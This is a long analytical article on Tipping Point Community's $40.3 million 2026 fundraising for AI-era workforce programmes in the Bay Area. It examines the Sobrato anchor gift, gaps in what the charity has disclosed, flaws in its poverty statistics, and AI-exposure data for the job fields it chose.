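# Tipping Point Community's $40 Million to Prepare Bay Area Workers for AI

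## What Tipping Point raised, from whom and for what

Tipping Point Community is a San Francisco nonprofit that raises money from wealthy individuals, companies and foundations and grants it to organisations fighting poverty in the Bay Area. Daniel Lurie, now the city's mayor, founded it in 2005 and stepped down as chief executive in 2019. Sam Cobbs runs it today. On 8 May 2026, the morning after its annual fundraising gala, Tipping Point Community (2026) announced that it had raised $40,287,321 to prepare low-income workers and families for an economy changed by artificial intelligence. Sue and John A. Sobrato and Sobrato Philanthropies gave $25 million of this. The total was about twice the gala's previous record, set a year earlier.

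### How the organisation works

Tipping Point funds nonprofits that train workers or house families, rather than providing those services itself. Its staff examine the nonprofits' leadership, finances and results, and fund the ones they judge strongest. Funding is by invitation only, and the median first-year grant is about $168,000, according to Impala's *TIPPING POINT COMMUNITY*, a profile on a nonprofit data site. The grants are unrestricted, according to Tipping Point Community's *Investor Report* (2025), so grantees may spend the money on salaries or rent as well as on particular courses or services. Tipping Point also gives grantees management advice, pays for research on poverty, and supports groups that lobby for changes in state policy.

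Tipping Point Community's *Annual Impact Report 2025* says the charity spent $34.3 million in the year to June 2025 and funded about 109 organisations. Employment, the category closest to an appeal about workers and AI, received $6 million, less than a fifth of the total. Housing received $16.1 million, education $5.7 million and early childhood $4.6 million. The remaining $1.9 million went to research and special projects.

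Tipping Point's board members pay all of its operating costs, including the cost of the gala, so the organisation can promise other donors that every dollar they give will reach the community. Tipping Point Community (2024) added that the money from that year's gala would do so "in the next year".

The gala, which Tipping Point calls the Benefit, is its biggest fundraising night of the year. Wikipedia's *Tipping Point Community* gives revenue of $41.3 million for fiscal 2023, when the Benefit brought in $13.4 million, or about a third. The rest comes from foundations, companies and individuals who give at other times.

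Lurie remained connected with the organisation after he left. He and his wife, Becca Prowda, are on its donor list for the year to June 2025, in the $25,000 to $49,999 band. KQED's *Lurie’s Nonprofit Is Giving San Francisco $11 Million to Prevent Family Homelessness* reports that Tipping Point has also agreed to put that sum into a city pilot programme.

### The Sobrato gift

The Sobratos' donation is what fundraisers call an anchor gift, a large sum, announced first or most prominently, that is meant to attract other donors. The gift is very large by Tipping Point's standards. In its 2010 annual report, Tipping Point said it had raised just over $25 million in total in its first five years.

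John A. Sobrato is a property developer. The family's firm, The Sobrato Organization, includes both its business and its philanthropy. Lisa Sobrato Sonsini set up the family foundation in 1996 to combine several generations' giving, according to the programme of Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Innovation Summit 2025*. The foundation is now part of Sobrato Philanthropies. The family says it has given more than $1.5 billion to causes in the region. A headline from about October 2025 on The Sobrato Organization's news page lists its Silicon Valley giving as $40.9 million. If that figure covers one year, as such rankings usually do, the Tipping Point gift equals about three-fifths of it.

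The donors described their giving as a response to a widening gap. John A. Sobrato said in the announcement that hard work and opportunity could once change a family's path in Silicon Valley, but that the promise was not reaching everyone and "AI is accelerating that divide faster than most people realize." He called support for Tipping Point's work "the most important investment we can make right now". "AI is going to reshape the economy, whether we're ready for it or not," Alexa Cortes Culwell, the president of Sobrato Philanthropies, said in its *Tipping Point Press Release* (2026). She added that the family wanted a transition that "benefits all of our communities, and not just some".

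Tipping Point described the gift's purpose a little differently from that of the whole appeal. The $25 million is meant to encourage further support for "pathways to economic mobility" for low-wage families in insecure housing across Silicon Valley. That wording would fit almost any job-training or education grant of the past twenty years, whether or not it involved AI.

### The four areas of investment

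Tipping Point has divided the effort into four areas.

- Sector-based career pathways will pay for training designed with employers in one industry, usually with screening, a credential and help finding work, in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing, infrastructure and energy that Tipping Point calls "AI-resilient" because it expects demand for workers there to last as AI spreads.
- Work-based learning will widen access to apprenticeships and other earn-and-learn programmes, in which people gain skills and credentials through paid work, by way of the Opportunity Fund, a four-year project to give about 300 people money and coaching while they train.
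- Investment in young people aged 15 to 24 will combine help with education, employment and housing, so that fewer of them become disconnected, meaning neither in school nor in work.
- AI tools for nonprofits will help grantees use AI in their own operations, building on an existing partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

Early childhood is missing from the list, and housing appears only as part of the help for young people. Together, those two portfolios received about 60 per cent of Tipping Point's grant money in the year to June 2025. Either they will now depend on other income, or the AI appeal describes the organisation's plans more loosely than it seems to.

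### The total beside earlier years

Excluding the Sobratos' $25 million, Tipping Point raised $15,287,321, which it rounded to $15 million. Its announcements give totals for five earlier galas, but not for every year in between.

| Year | Raised at the Benefit | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $16 million | more than 1,200 |
| 2018 | more than $15 million | more than 1,000 |
| 2023 | $13.4 million | nearly 700 |
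| 2024 | more than $14.5 million | nearly 1,000 |
| 2025 | $20 million | more than 1,000 |
| 2026, whole total | $40.3 million | not published |
| 2026, without the Sobrato gift | $15.3 million | not published |

The rest of the 2026 Benefit raised $15.3 million, an ordinary result slightly below the $15.8 million average of the five earlier totals. It was less than the sum in Tipping Point Community's *Tipping Point raises $16 million in record-breaking evening* (2017) and about the same as the $15 million in Tipping Point Community (2018). These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and $15.3 million buys considerably less in 2026 than $15 million did in 2018. The remainder was more than the 2024 total and the $13.4 million in Tipping Point Community's *Tipping Point Annual Fundraising Event Generates $13.4 Million for Poverty Solutions* (2023).

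This comparison leaves out the anchor gift in one year only, so it would be unfair if the 2025 total also included a large gift. There is no sign that it did. Tipping Point Community's *CEO Sam Cobbs Calls for Bold Action in Changing Times* (2025) credits the record $20 million to the more than 1,000 people at the 20th-anniversary event and mentions no leading donor. The donor list for the year to June 2025, which should include that gala if it took place in the spring as usual, has seven donors at $1 million or more. The list for the year before, when the gala raised $14.5 million, had eight, according to Tipping Point Community's *Annual Impact Report 2024*. So the 2025 increase did not come from having more million-dollar donors. One of the seven could still have given far more than $1 million, because the top band has no upper limit and two of them are anonymous.

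Sobrato Philanthropies is not among the named donors in the bands above $10,000 in either year. The 2025 list does include Lisa and Matt Sonsini, at $100,000 to $249,999, and she is apparently the Lisa Sonsini who set up the Sobrato family's foundation. So the family knew Tipping Point before 2026 but had not publicly backed it on anything like this scale.

The figures don't show that the anchor gift drew in more money from others that night, as anchor gifts are supposed to. Sobrato Philanthropies wrote that "the impact was immediate" and cited the $40 million total as evidence, but most of that total is the gift itself. The other donors gave about $4.7 million less than guests gave in 2025. An anniversary year may be hard to repeat, and nobody can know what the other donors would have given without the Sobratos' gift. Some donors may also respond later in the year.

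### New work or a new name for old work

Press coverage treated the announcement as a change of direction. The Sobrato Organization's news page carries the headline "Lurie's old anti-poverty nonprofit has a new focus: Preparing workers for AI". Hoodline's *SF Poverty Fighter Bets On AI Job Retraining* (2026), an AI-assisted article that relays reporting by The San Francisco Standard, called it a pivot and quoted Cobbs describing it as "part of a larger shift". Tipping Point described the change more modestly in its own release, saying the effort "builds on" its long-standing work in career pathways, education and nonprofit support, and spoke of "sharpening each program" for an AI-driven economy.

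Tipping Point's earlier work supports the modest version. In the year to June 2024, it was already spending $4.8 million on employment. Its grantees included Rising Sun Center for Opportunity, an Oakland group that prepares people for the construction trades, and the California EDGE Coalition, which had helped to protect $25 million in the state budget for youth apprenticeships. At the time, Tipping Point described Rising Sun's work as preparation for green jobs and a changing climate. It now groups construction and energy jobs under AI resilience, and the training for them may not need to change much.

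Tipping Point Community was citing AI in its appeals to donors at least eight months before the gala. The *Investor Report* of September 2025 opens its section on employment with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It then recommends courses in healthcare and the skilled trades at Jewish Vocational Service (JVS), a training organisation more than fifty years old, as "less vulnerable to automation". JVS also trains IT support specialists and data analysts, whose jobs are harder to describe that way. Two months later, in a release about rising poverty, Tipping Point named training, apprenticeships and college completion among its priorities. Its partnership with Anthropic dates from December 2025. An earlier partnership with the Bay Area Host Committee, which organises large sporting events, was also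 about workforce development, according to Tipping Point's list of past releases.

So the programmes are mostly old, though the argument for them is fairly new. The substantive change could be the amount. At the 2025 rate of $6 million a year, $40.3 million would pay for nearly seven years of employment grants. Employment and education grants together came to only $11.7 million that year. If Tipping Point puts the whole sum into the four areas within a few years, the balance of its work will change a great deal.

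Some of the money may not be additional. Tipping Point said in 2025 that that year's Benefit would fund its grantmaking for the following year, without singling out any one cause, and grantees in every portfolio rely on that income. In 2026 it labeled the entire total as funding to prepare workers for AI, including the $15.3 million that resembles a normal year's proceeds. At least part of that $15.3 million will probably go to grants Tipping Point would have made anyway. The Sobratos' $25 million is much more likely to be new money, although that also depends on what the family would otherwise have given to other Bay Area charities.

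### The pledge of $1 billion

Tipping Point also presented the $40 million as a step towards a larger goal it had set ten months earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a spending law that Tipping Point said would cut more than $1 trillion over a decade from programmes for people in poverty. San Francisco, facing a deficit, was preparing to cut $185 million from nonprofits and grants. Cobbs expected people who lost public help to turn to the organisations Tipping Point funds. In response, Tipping Point Community promised in *Tipping Point to Accelerate Bay Area Giving to $1 Billion* (2025) to raise and invest more.

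Tipping Point's fundraising goal can be read in two ways. The organisation said that it had raised over $500 million in its first 20 years, an average of about $25 million a year, and would increase this to over $1 billion in the next ten. Read literally, that means raising about $100 million a year, four times the earlier pace. But in the same announcement, Tipping Point also spoke of doubling its fundraising. Doubling the pace would mean raising about $50 million a year, which would bring its all-time total to $1 billion after ten years.

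The difference affects whether the gala keeps Tipping Point "on track", as the May 2026 release claims. If its income outside the gala is still about what it was in fiscal 2023, roughly $28 million, the 2026 Benefit would bring the year's total to around $68 million. That is well above the lower reading of the target and about a third short of the higher one. The total also counts the Sobrato gift in full in one year. Without another gift of that size every year, and with nothing else changed, annual income would fall to about $43 million, below both targets.

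### What Tipping Point has not disclosed

Tipping Point has published the exact total but very little about how it will spend the money. It has not said how much each of the four areas will receive. The announcement leaves room for quite different uses of the money, such as $30 million for job training, or $10 million for training and the rest for youth housing and software for nonprofits. The organisation's annual reports may not show the split later, because they divide spending among housing, education, employment and early childhood, and the new areas span those categories. Unrestricted grants will also be hard to trace, because once a training organisation has one, nobody can identify which part of its budget is the AI money.

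The payment schedule is also unknown. "Raised" in a fundraising announcement commonly includes pledges, and Tipping Point's donor lists count gifts committed during the year. Tipping Point reported that a $10 million pledge made in fiscal 2014 to an earlier campaign, SF Gives, was payable over five years, with $2.35 million available for grants in the first. If the Sobratos also paid over five years, at $5 million a year, the 2026 Benefit would supply about $20 million in its first year, almost exactly what the 2025 Benefit raised. This is only an illustration, since the family may have paid the whole sum at once.

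There are also no numeric targets for people trained, jobs found or wages gained, which is a little surprising because Tipping Point advertises its attention to results. It already collects the kinds of figures needed for such targets, including completion rates, starting wages, and earnings three years after training. In 2017 it set a target for its $100 million homelessness campaign, which was to halve chronic homelessness in San Francisco by 2022.

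A fourth gap is whether the Sobrato gift can be spent throughout the Bay Area. Tipping Point works in six Bay Area counties and promises help to "Bay Area workers and families" in the headline of its announcement. But it describes the Sobrato gift as helping families "across Silicon Valley", and Sobrato Philanthropies also wrote of Silicon Valley workers, families and residents. Silicon Valley usually means Santa Clara County and the southern part of San Mateo County. If the donors have restricted their gift to that area, 62 per cent of the money could not be spent on people in Oakland, Richmond or San Francisco. Neither party has mentioned a restriction, and the wording may only reflect the family's interest in the area.

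Reporting since the announcement has not filled these gaps. Davis Vanguard's *Bay Area Nonprofit Gets $40M Amid AI Widening Economic Divide Warnings* repeats the figures and quotations from the release. Tipping Point Community's *Bay Area anti-poverty nonprofit takes on AI-driven economy* (2026) lists the headlines of two San Francisco Examiner articles, one on the sum raised and the evening, the other on preparing workers for AI. In late July 2026, Tipping Point Community's *Press and Media Coverage* page still led with the May announcement.

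In November, Tipping Point published a new report on poverty in the region. It came out the day Anthropic went public, which made some of the company's employees and investors millionaires. Cobbs asked the newly rich to give locally and said that some technology leaders had "already stepped up", according to Focal News' *1.8 Million Bay Area Residents Living in or Near Poverty* (2026). The article does not cover how Tipping Point is spending the $40 million. Each spring's Benefit usually pays for grants from July to the following June. If Tipping Point keeps to that schedule, a full year of the spending will not be complete until mid-2027.

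## The poverty figures behind the appeal

Tipping Point argues for the $40 million partly by citing a rise in poverty, writing in its May 2026 release that 245,000 more Bay Area residents had fallen into poverty in nine months of 2023. That figure, from a report it published in November 2025, is nearly twice what the ordinary annual data support. It comes from comparing two estimates that researchers made in different ways. The number of people in poverty did rise, and between 2021 and 2023 it rose by more than 245,000.

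### How the California Poverty Measure works

Both estimates come from the California Poverty Measure, which the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality produces with the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). Researchers compare a family's resources with a poverty line that covers food, clothing, shelter and utilities, and is higher where housing costs more. They count earnings and other cash, tax credits, and the value of help such as housing vouchers, school meals and CalFresh, California's version of food stamps. They then subtract taxes and spending the family can't avoid, such as child care and medical bills.

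In the six counties that Tipping Point serves, the poverty line in 2023 averaged $28,081 a year for one adult and $52,715 for two adults with two children, according to Tipping Point Community's *Shedding Light on Bay Area Poverty* (2025). A family with less than half the amount set by its poverty line is in deep poverty. A family between the line and one and a half times the line, which is $79,073 for the family of four, is near poverty. Across California, the poverty line for the same family of four averaged $43,990.

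A hypothetical couple has two children in 2023. One parent works full time, and the family has $48,000 after tax. Tax credits, school meals and a small CalFresh benefit add $6,000, while child care, commuting and medical bills use up $3,000. That leaves $51,000, which is $1,715 below the regional line, so all four count as poor under the measure.

Whether the family counts as poor depends partly on where they live. Their $51,000 is just above the poverty line in Alameda County ($49,920) but about $5,000 below the line in San Francisco ($56,042). Without the $6,000 in benefits, they would be poor in all six counties. In 2022, when the regional line was $48,862, an income of $51,000 would have kept them out of poverty. Because the cost of living has risen, a family can become poor on this measure even if its income stays the same.

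The official federal measure would not class this family as poor in either year. It counts only cash income before tax, and its 2024 poverty line for a family of four was the same $32,130 in San Francisco as in rural Mississippi. The California measure is better suited to a region as expensive as the Bay Area.

### What the 2025 report found

Tipping Point put the region's poverty rate at 16.3 per cent in 2023, or about 1.02 million people. Another 790,000 were near poverty. These two groups make up the "more than 1.8 million" people cited in its publicity, or nearly three in ten residents. The deep poverty rate was 4.8 per cent.

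Half of the people in poverty belonged to families with at least one full-time, year-round worker. Tipping Point summarizes this as "Half of people living in poverty have full-time jobs", which is a different claim because many of these people are children or other relatives of the worker. The share was about the same in early 2023, at 49.5 per cent, according to Tipping Point Community's *Shedding Light on Bay Area Poverty* (2023).

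Cobbs told KQED that full-time work "is no longer the remedy for poverty in the Bay Area", but his organisation's own table shows that steady full-time work still protects most families. The poverty rate was 9.2 per cent in families with a full-time, year-round worker, 45.6 per cent where the most anyone worked was part time, and 48.4 per cent where nobody was in the labour force. Families who are poor despite full-time work need higher pay or lower costs, and job training is supposed to lead to better-paid work. Training can do much less for poor people past working age. The poverty rate among residents aged 65 and over was 19.6 per cent, higher than among children or younger adults.

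### Testing the nine-month claim

According to the report, the poverty rate rose 4.1 percentage points, from 12.2 per cent in March 2023 to 16.3 per cent in December. The 245,000 figure is the increase in the number of people in poverty, from about 775,000 to 1.02 million.

The 12.2 per cent figure was a special estimate for January to March 2023. PPIC normally measures poverty over a calendar year and made this estimate to give a more current picture while pandemic aid was ending. The Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality describes the method as "experimental" and says researchers first developed it to deal with gaps in pandemic-era data. Tipping Point mentioned in a footnote that the figure came from a "one-time catch-up effort", but did not warn readers against comparing it with the later figure.

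The 16.3 per cent is the ordinary estimate for the whole of 2023, although Tipping Point labelled it "2023 Q4" in its charts. It includes the same January to March period as the earlier figure. If the two figures were comparable, poverty would have had to average about 17.7 per cent over the remaining nine months to bring the year up to 16.3.

Tipping Point printed the ordinary annual rates in a table in the appendix to the same report, beside the special estimates and the rates for all of California.

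| | Bay Area, ordinary | Bay Area, special | California, ordinary | California, special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.5% | | 16.4% | |
| 2021 | 10.8% | 11.6% (fall) | 10.5% | 11.7% (fall) |
| 2022 | 14.2% | | 15.2% | |
| 2023 | 16.3% | 12.2% (January to March) | 16.9% | 13.2% (January to March) |

On the ordinary measure, Bay Area poverty rose by 2.1 points between 2022 and 2023, about half the headline jump. That is about 130,000 people in a population of roughly 6.3 million, over a year rather than nine months. PPIC's fact sheet on 2023 put the statewide rise from 2022 at 1.7 points, also about half the 3.6 that Tipping Point gave. This reduces the gap between the Bay Area's rise and the state's to 0.4 points, too little to support the claim that the region did worse.

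Mixing the two series also makes poverty appear to fall from 14.2 per cent in 2022 to 12.2 per cent in early 2023 and then rise sharply. Nobody reported such a fall at the time. Tipping Point's 2023 report described poverty as rising in those months, because it compared the 12.2 per cent with the special estimate for fall 2021.

There was already a hint in 2023 that the special estimate was too low. The Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure, on which the California measure is modelled, put the state's rate at 16.4 per cent for 2022. Tipping Point noted the gap in its 2023 report and reasonably argued that the California figure was probably more accurate, since surveys tend to miss some of the benefits people receive. But the ordinary California estimate for 2022 later came out at 15.2 per cent, closer to the Census figure than to the special one.

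The low of 10.8 per cent in 2021 does not have this problem. Stanford lists calendar-year estimates for 2021 separately from the experimental ones for that fall, which put the Bay Area rate at 11.6 per cent. Inland News Today's *An in-depth look at California’s poverty trends over time* (2026), which reprints a PPIC analysis, gives the ordinary statewide rate for 2021 as 10.5 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to compare 2021 with 2023, when the rate was 5.5 points higher. Tipping Point could have used this larger and sounder figure, but it would have had to add that temporary federal aid kept poverty unusually low in 2021.

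The poverty rate rose by 3.4 points in 2022 and 2.1 in 2023, so the increase was already slowing in the months when, Cobbs told KQED, the region had "one of the fastest regional increases in recent history". The 2023 rate matched that of 2016 and was still below the 18.7 per cent of 2011, so the increase did not wipe out all the progress of the previous decade, although the report's heading suggests it did.

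#### Margins of error

All of these rates come from surveys, and the 16.3 per cent has a margin of error of 0.9 points either way. If the margin for 2022 was about the same, the rate rose by 2.1 points between the two years, give or take 1.3. That is an increase of somewhere between 50,000 and 210,000 people, a range that excludes both zero and 245,000.

Smaller groups have larger margins of error. The rate for Black residents was 22.1 per cent, plus or minus 4.2, and for Latino residents 26 per cent, plus or minus 2.4. Tipping Point measured the rise for each group from early 2023, so those increases have the same flaw as the regional increase.

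The county comparisons are weaker still. Tipping Point reported that San Francisco's poverty rate had risen most sharply and was now the highest, at 17.5 per cent, against 16.3 per cent in Alameda County. But the later county figures are averages of 2022 and 2023, according to another footnote, so they can't be used to measure change between March and December of one year. The gap between the two counties is also small relative to the likely errors, since the related San Francisco estimates in the appendix have margins of about 1.5 percentage points.

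### Living costs, lost benefits and federal cuts

Tipping Point gave three main causes for the rise in poverty: living costs that grew faster than incomes, the end of pandemic aid, and a loss of benefits among families just above the poverty line. It did not measure AI's effect on jobs, wages or prices. Most of the increase since 2021 had happened by the end of 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, so AI is unlikely to have caused much of it.

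Living costs are the broadest of the three. Between 2016 and 2023, household income in the region rose by 34 per cent, while the poverty line for a family of four rose by 46 per cent. From 2021 to 2023, income rose by 10 per cent and the poverty line by 18 per cent. The income figures cover households in general, so they don't show how far the wages of poor families fell behind.

The end of pandemic aid explains more of the rise in poverty in 2022 than in 2023. In 2021, when Congress had temporarily expanded the federal Child Tax Credit, the credit lowered Bay Area poverty by 1.3 points. In 2022 it lowered poverty by 0.3 points. Stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits had also stopped. By early 2023 the only major expansion left was the extra CalFresh money, which ended that April.

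Food programmes account for more of the 2023 increase. CalFresh reduced poverty by 1.4 points in 2022 and 0.9 in 2023, while school meals reduced it by 0.8 points in 2022 and 0.2 in 2023. The combined decline in these effects equals about half of that year's rise in poverty. This calculation is rough because the effects of the programmes overlap and some are smaller than the margins of error.

The third cause is that families lose benefits as their wages rise. Congress has set the income limits for these benefits for the whole country, so families can lose them even if their rent has gone up by as much as their pay. This is also why public help reduces poverty less in the Bay Area than elsewhere. All the main programmes together lowered the region's poverty rate by 2.8 points in 2023, keeping more than 175,000 people above the poverty line, compared with 6.7 points across California. If a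 training programme raises someone's wages, the family can lose some of its benefits, so the increase in earnings overstates the family's gain.

Ali Sutton, Tipping Point's chief program officer, expects the federal spending law of July 2025 to make poverty worse. *The Poverty Impact of New Federal SNAP Food Assistance Work Requirements* (Saucedo and Kimberlin, 2026), written for Stanford with funding from Tipping Point, examines one part of the law, the new work rules for food stamps. Figures from 2023 give a rough idea of how much food aid affects the poverty rate. CalFresh kept about 55,000 Bay Area residents out of poverty that year. Without it, the rate would have been 0.9 points higher, a difference of less than a quarter of the headline increase.

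The cuts could still do significant harm that the poverty rate doesn't measure. Most food aid recipients who are already poor would become poorer without changing the rate. Losing health insurance might not change it either, unless a family then spent more on medical care.

The cuts had little visible effect on California's poverty rate by 2025. On the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, it was 17.7 per cent in 2024 and 17.3 per cent in 2025. In *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025*, Horsley and Lang (2026) reported that the official national rate fell but warned that cuts to the safety net could reverse the decline.

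### Whether AI is pushing up rents

When presenting the 2025 report, Cobbs said in Tipping Point Community's *Bay Area Poverty Backslides* (2025) that cuts to public help would make matters worse, "especially as the AI boom pushes rents even higher". He gave no rent figures, and the report's data stop in 2023. His claim is a prediction and could be right even though AI played little part in the earlier rise.

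AI companies could push up rents by hiring well-paid people, who compete for a limited number of homes. Renters with lower incomes might then pay more, move further out or crowd in with relatives. Renters have the most to lose. In 2023, 27.3 per cent of Bay Area renters were in poverty and another 19.2 per cent were near it, whereas 9.4 per cent of owners with a mortgage were in poverty. If higher rents raised Alameda County's poverty line by $1,500, the invented family there would go from $1,080 above it to $420 below.

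The evidence that this is happening is suggestive at best. California Policy Lab's *Priced Out of the Bay*, a study from July 2026, found that more people had moved to San Francisco than had left since mid-2024, after heavy losses during the pandemic. More arrivals should mean more competition for flats. But some of them may be part of the city's recovery from the pandemic, and the count doesn't distinguish AI engineers from other movers. The study also found that Bay Area rents were twice the national average and that nearly half of renters spent more than 30 per cent of their income on housing. Those figures don't show how much rents rose in 2025 or 2026, and the Bay Area was expensive long before the AI boom.

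Local reporters have made the connection more directly. In June 2026, *Trying to buy a house?* (Levy, 2026) reported soaring housing costs as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. A month later, *A $65K job at Anthropic becomes a flashpoint in S.F’s affordability crisis* (Pho, 2026) described a frantic property market and employees who were about to get rich from their shares and drive up rents. Levy wrote about buying a home, and the rent increase in Pho's article was still a prediction. House prices can affect rents, because people who can't afford to buy keep renting, but the two don't always move together.

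A proper test would compare rents in 2025 and 2026 in areas with a lot of AI hiring against rents in similar areas without it, and would allow for how few homes the region builds. It would also need to separate new leases from existing ones, because San Francisco limits yearly rent increases for many sitting tenants. A jump in advertised rents may therefore take years to reach the low-income families who already live there. Cobbs's claim is plausible, and probably right about the direction for new leases in San Francisco, but the evidence doesn't yet support an estimate of how many people have become poor as a result.

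### The November 2026 report

Tipping Point published a poverty report on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after its previous one. The number of people in or near poverty was again more than 1.8 million, according to Focal News, whose article gives neither a poverty rate nor the year of the data.

The data are probably for 2024, since PPIC had published statewide results for that year by September. California's poverty rate rose from 16.9 per cent in 2023 to 17.4 per cent in 2024, and the number of people in or near poverty grew by about 3 per cent, from 13.2 million to 13.6 million. The same growth in the Bay Area would take its total from 1.81 million to about 1.87 million, which Tipping Point could still call "more than 1.8 million". Since the headline figure is unchanged, the Bay Area total may have risen slightly or not at all, but a change like the one in 2022 is very unlikely.

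A simpler measure also points to a pause. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission's *Poverty* (2026) counts people with incomes below twice the federal poverty line, in a larger region that includes Napa and Solano counties. In 2024, 18 per cent of residents were below that level, the same as the year before and close to the region's 2019 low. The commission's measure excludes benefits and local rents, which account for most of the rise in the California measure, so both results can be right. Cash incomes kept up fairly well with national prices, while the cost of living in the Bay Area rose and public benefits shrank.

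The biggest change between the two reports was in the argument Tipping Point based on them. In 2025 Cobbs talked about wages, living costs and government cuts, and mentioned the AI boom as something that would make rents worse. In 2026 he called the wealth the boom had created "something we should celebrate", and asked, "Who gets to share in that prosperity?"

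## Training for jobs that AI is expected to spare

Tipping Point's first area of investment is sector-based training in healthcare, manufacturing, infrastructure and energy, which it calls "AI-resilient". It also promises "on-ramps" for workers who need new skills as the economy changes. It has not published the criteria it used to pick these fields, or a list of occupations. That matters because AI is likely to have very different effects on jobs within the same field, such as nurses and billing clerks at a hospital, or line workers and call-centre staff at an electricity company.

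### How researchers measure AI exposure

Most claims that a job is safe from AI rest on a measure of AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. The best-known measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human experts and an AI model labeled each task by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts in full if the model alone could save that much time. In the most widely used version of the score, a task counts half if someone would first have to build software around the model, and zero if even that wouldn't save enough time. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks.

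Suppose a medical assistant's job consists of ten tasks of equal weight. The tasks below are typical of the job, but the ratings are invented.

- Summarising a patient's history and drafting written instructions are two tasks that a language model could speed up alone. They count 1 each.
- Booking appointments, completing insurance forms and updating records are three tasks that need software connected to the clinic's systems. They count 0.5 each.
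- Taking blood pressure, drawing blood, giving injections, sterilising instruments and preparing rooms are five tasks that a language model can't do. They count 0.

The total is 3.5 out of 10, a score of 0.35. The score would be 0.5 if the software-assisted tasks counted in full and 0.2 if they didn't count at all, so it depends heavily on how those tasks are weighted, which readers of the final ranking rarely see. An electrician with one exposed task in ten, such as writing up estimates, would score 0.1.

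Clinics might hire fewer medical assistants or see more patients with the same staff, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that they will employ 35 per cent fewer. The score also does not show whether any clinic has bought the software. Some researchers therefore measure what people already use AI for, by matching conversations with an AI model to the tasks in O*NET. This method is biased towards programmers and other early adopters, who account for much of the use.

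The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combine three measures of what AI could do and two measures based on actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau ranked 831 occupations on each measure, took each occupation's median rank for both kinds of measure, and sorted the occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The bureau warns that a low rating does not necessarily mean an occupation "is safe from future technological change".

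There are good reasons for the warning. The three theoretical measures are based on AI no more capable than the models of mid-2023, which current models far surpass. None of the five measures accounts for what robots can do. All five also treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, which can make a job look more replaceable than it is. In a clinic, for example, the person who draws blood often updates the records too, and if software takes over the records, the clinic still needs someone to draw blood.

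### Exposure and growth in the chosen fields

California's unemployment claims show why an industry is too broad a category to call resilient. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to the AI exposure of the jobs people had lost. It ranks 20 industries by the share of claims that came from highly exposed occupations. Finance ranks first, utilities fourth, manufacturing eleventh, health care fifteenth, construction nineteenth and agriculture last. Tipping Point calls energy a resilient field, but that label suits line workers much better than the industry as a whole. The industry looks quite exposed by this measure, presumably because utilities employ many office and customer service staff.

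Healthcare has the strongest outlook of the chosen fields. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), healthcare and social assistance will add 2.2 million jobs nationwide between 2025 and 2035, about 37 per cent of all new jobs. The bureau expects healthcare support jobs, such as nursing assistants and home health aides, to grow by 13.3 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for all jobs. The main reasons are an ageing population and more chronic illness, which don't depend on how AI develops.

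Energy employment is growing quickly from a small base. The bureau projects 9.8 per cent growth in utilities, the fastest of any major sector, but that is only 58,800 jobs nationwide. Solar installers and wind turbine technicians are among the five fastest-growing occupations, but together they will add fewer than 15,000 jobs. A Bay Area charity can place some people in these jobs, but too few to support a large programme. The bureau projects that employment of factory production workers will fall by 0.4 per cent.

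These projections assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The bureau says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. The healthcare forecast is probably the least sensitive to this, since it depends mostly on the population ageing, while the forecast for factory work is more sensitive.

High exposure is also a poor guide to which jobs will shrink. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. But one of the 18, medical secretaries and administrative assistants, grew fast along with the rest of healthcare. Without it, the fall was 1.6 per cent, according to a longer version of the story in the Daily Herald. TechInformed pointed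 out that customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, yet the bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5 per cent by 2035 and web development jobs to rise by nearly 4 per cent.

Exposure scores also leave out how well a worker would cope with losing a job. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre tried to measure this in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). They scored occupations on workers' savings, age and transferable skills, and on the number of jobs in their local area. About 37 million Americans worked in the most exposed quarter of occupations, and about 26.5 million of them were better placed than the typical worker to find another job. About 6 million combined high exposure with low adaptability. Most were women in clerical and administrative jobs.

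Goldman Sachs estimates that people displaced by AI already take about five weeks longer to find new work, with workers aged 35 and over hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). An office clerk in her forties with little savings therefore has a stronger claim on a retraining place than a laid-off software engineer. Tipping Point has not said which jobs it expects people to leave, though it has named the fields it wants them to enter.

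### When a hard-to-automate job depends on AI spending

Construction trades score low on exposure because a language model can't do physical work such as wiring a building. But these jobs also depend on demand for construction, and in 2026 a lot of that demand comes from AI companies, whose projects provide work only until the buildings are finished. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's estimate that employment in the kinds of construction that data centres use is 319,000 above its normal trend. The June estimate was 212,000.

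Construction as a whole added 120,000 jobs in the year to August 2026, according to Contractor's *US Construction Sector Sees Steady Job Growth with 120,000 New Positions* (2026). Goldman's estimate rose by nearly as much in six months. The two figures were calculated differently, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that construction unrelated to data centres is growing slowly, if at all.

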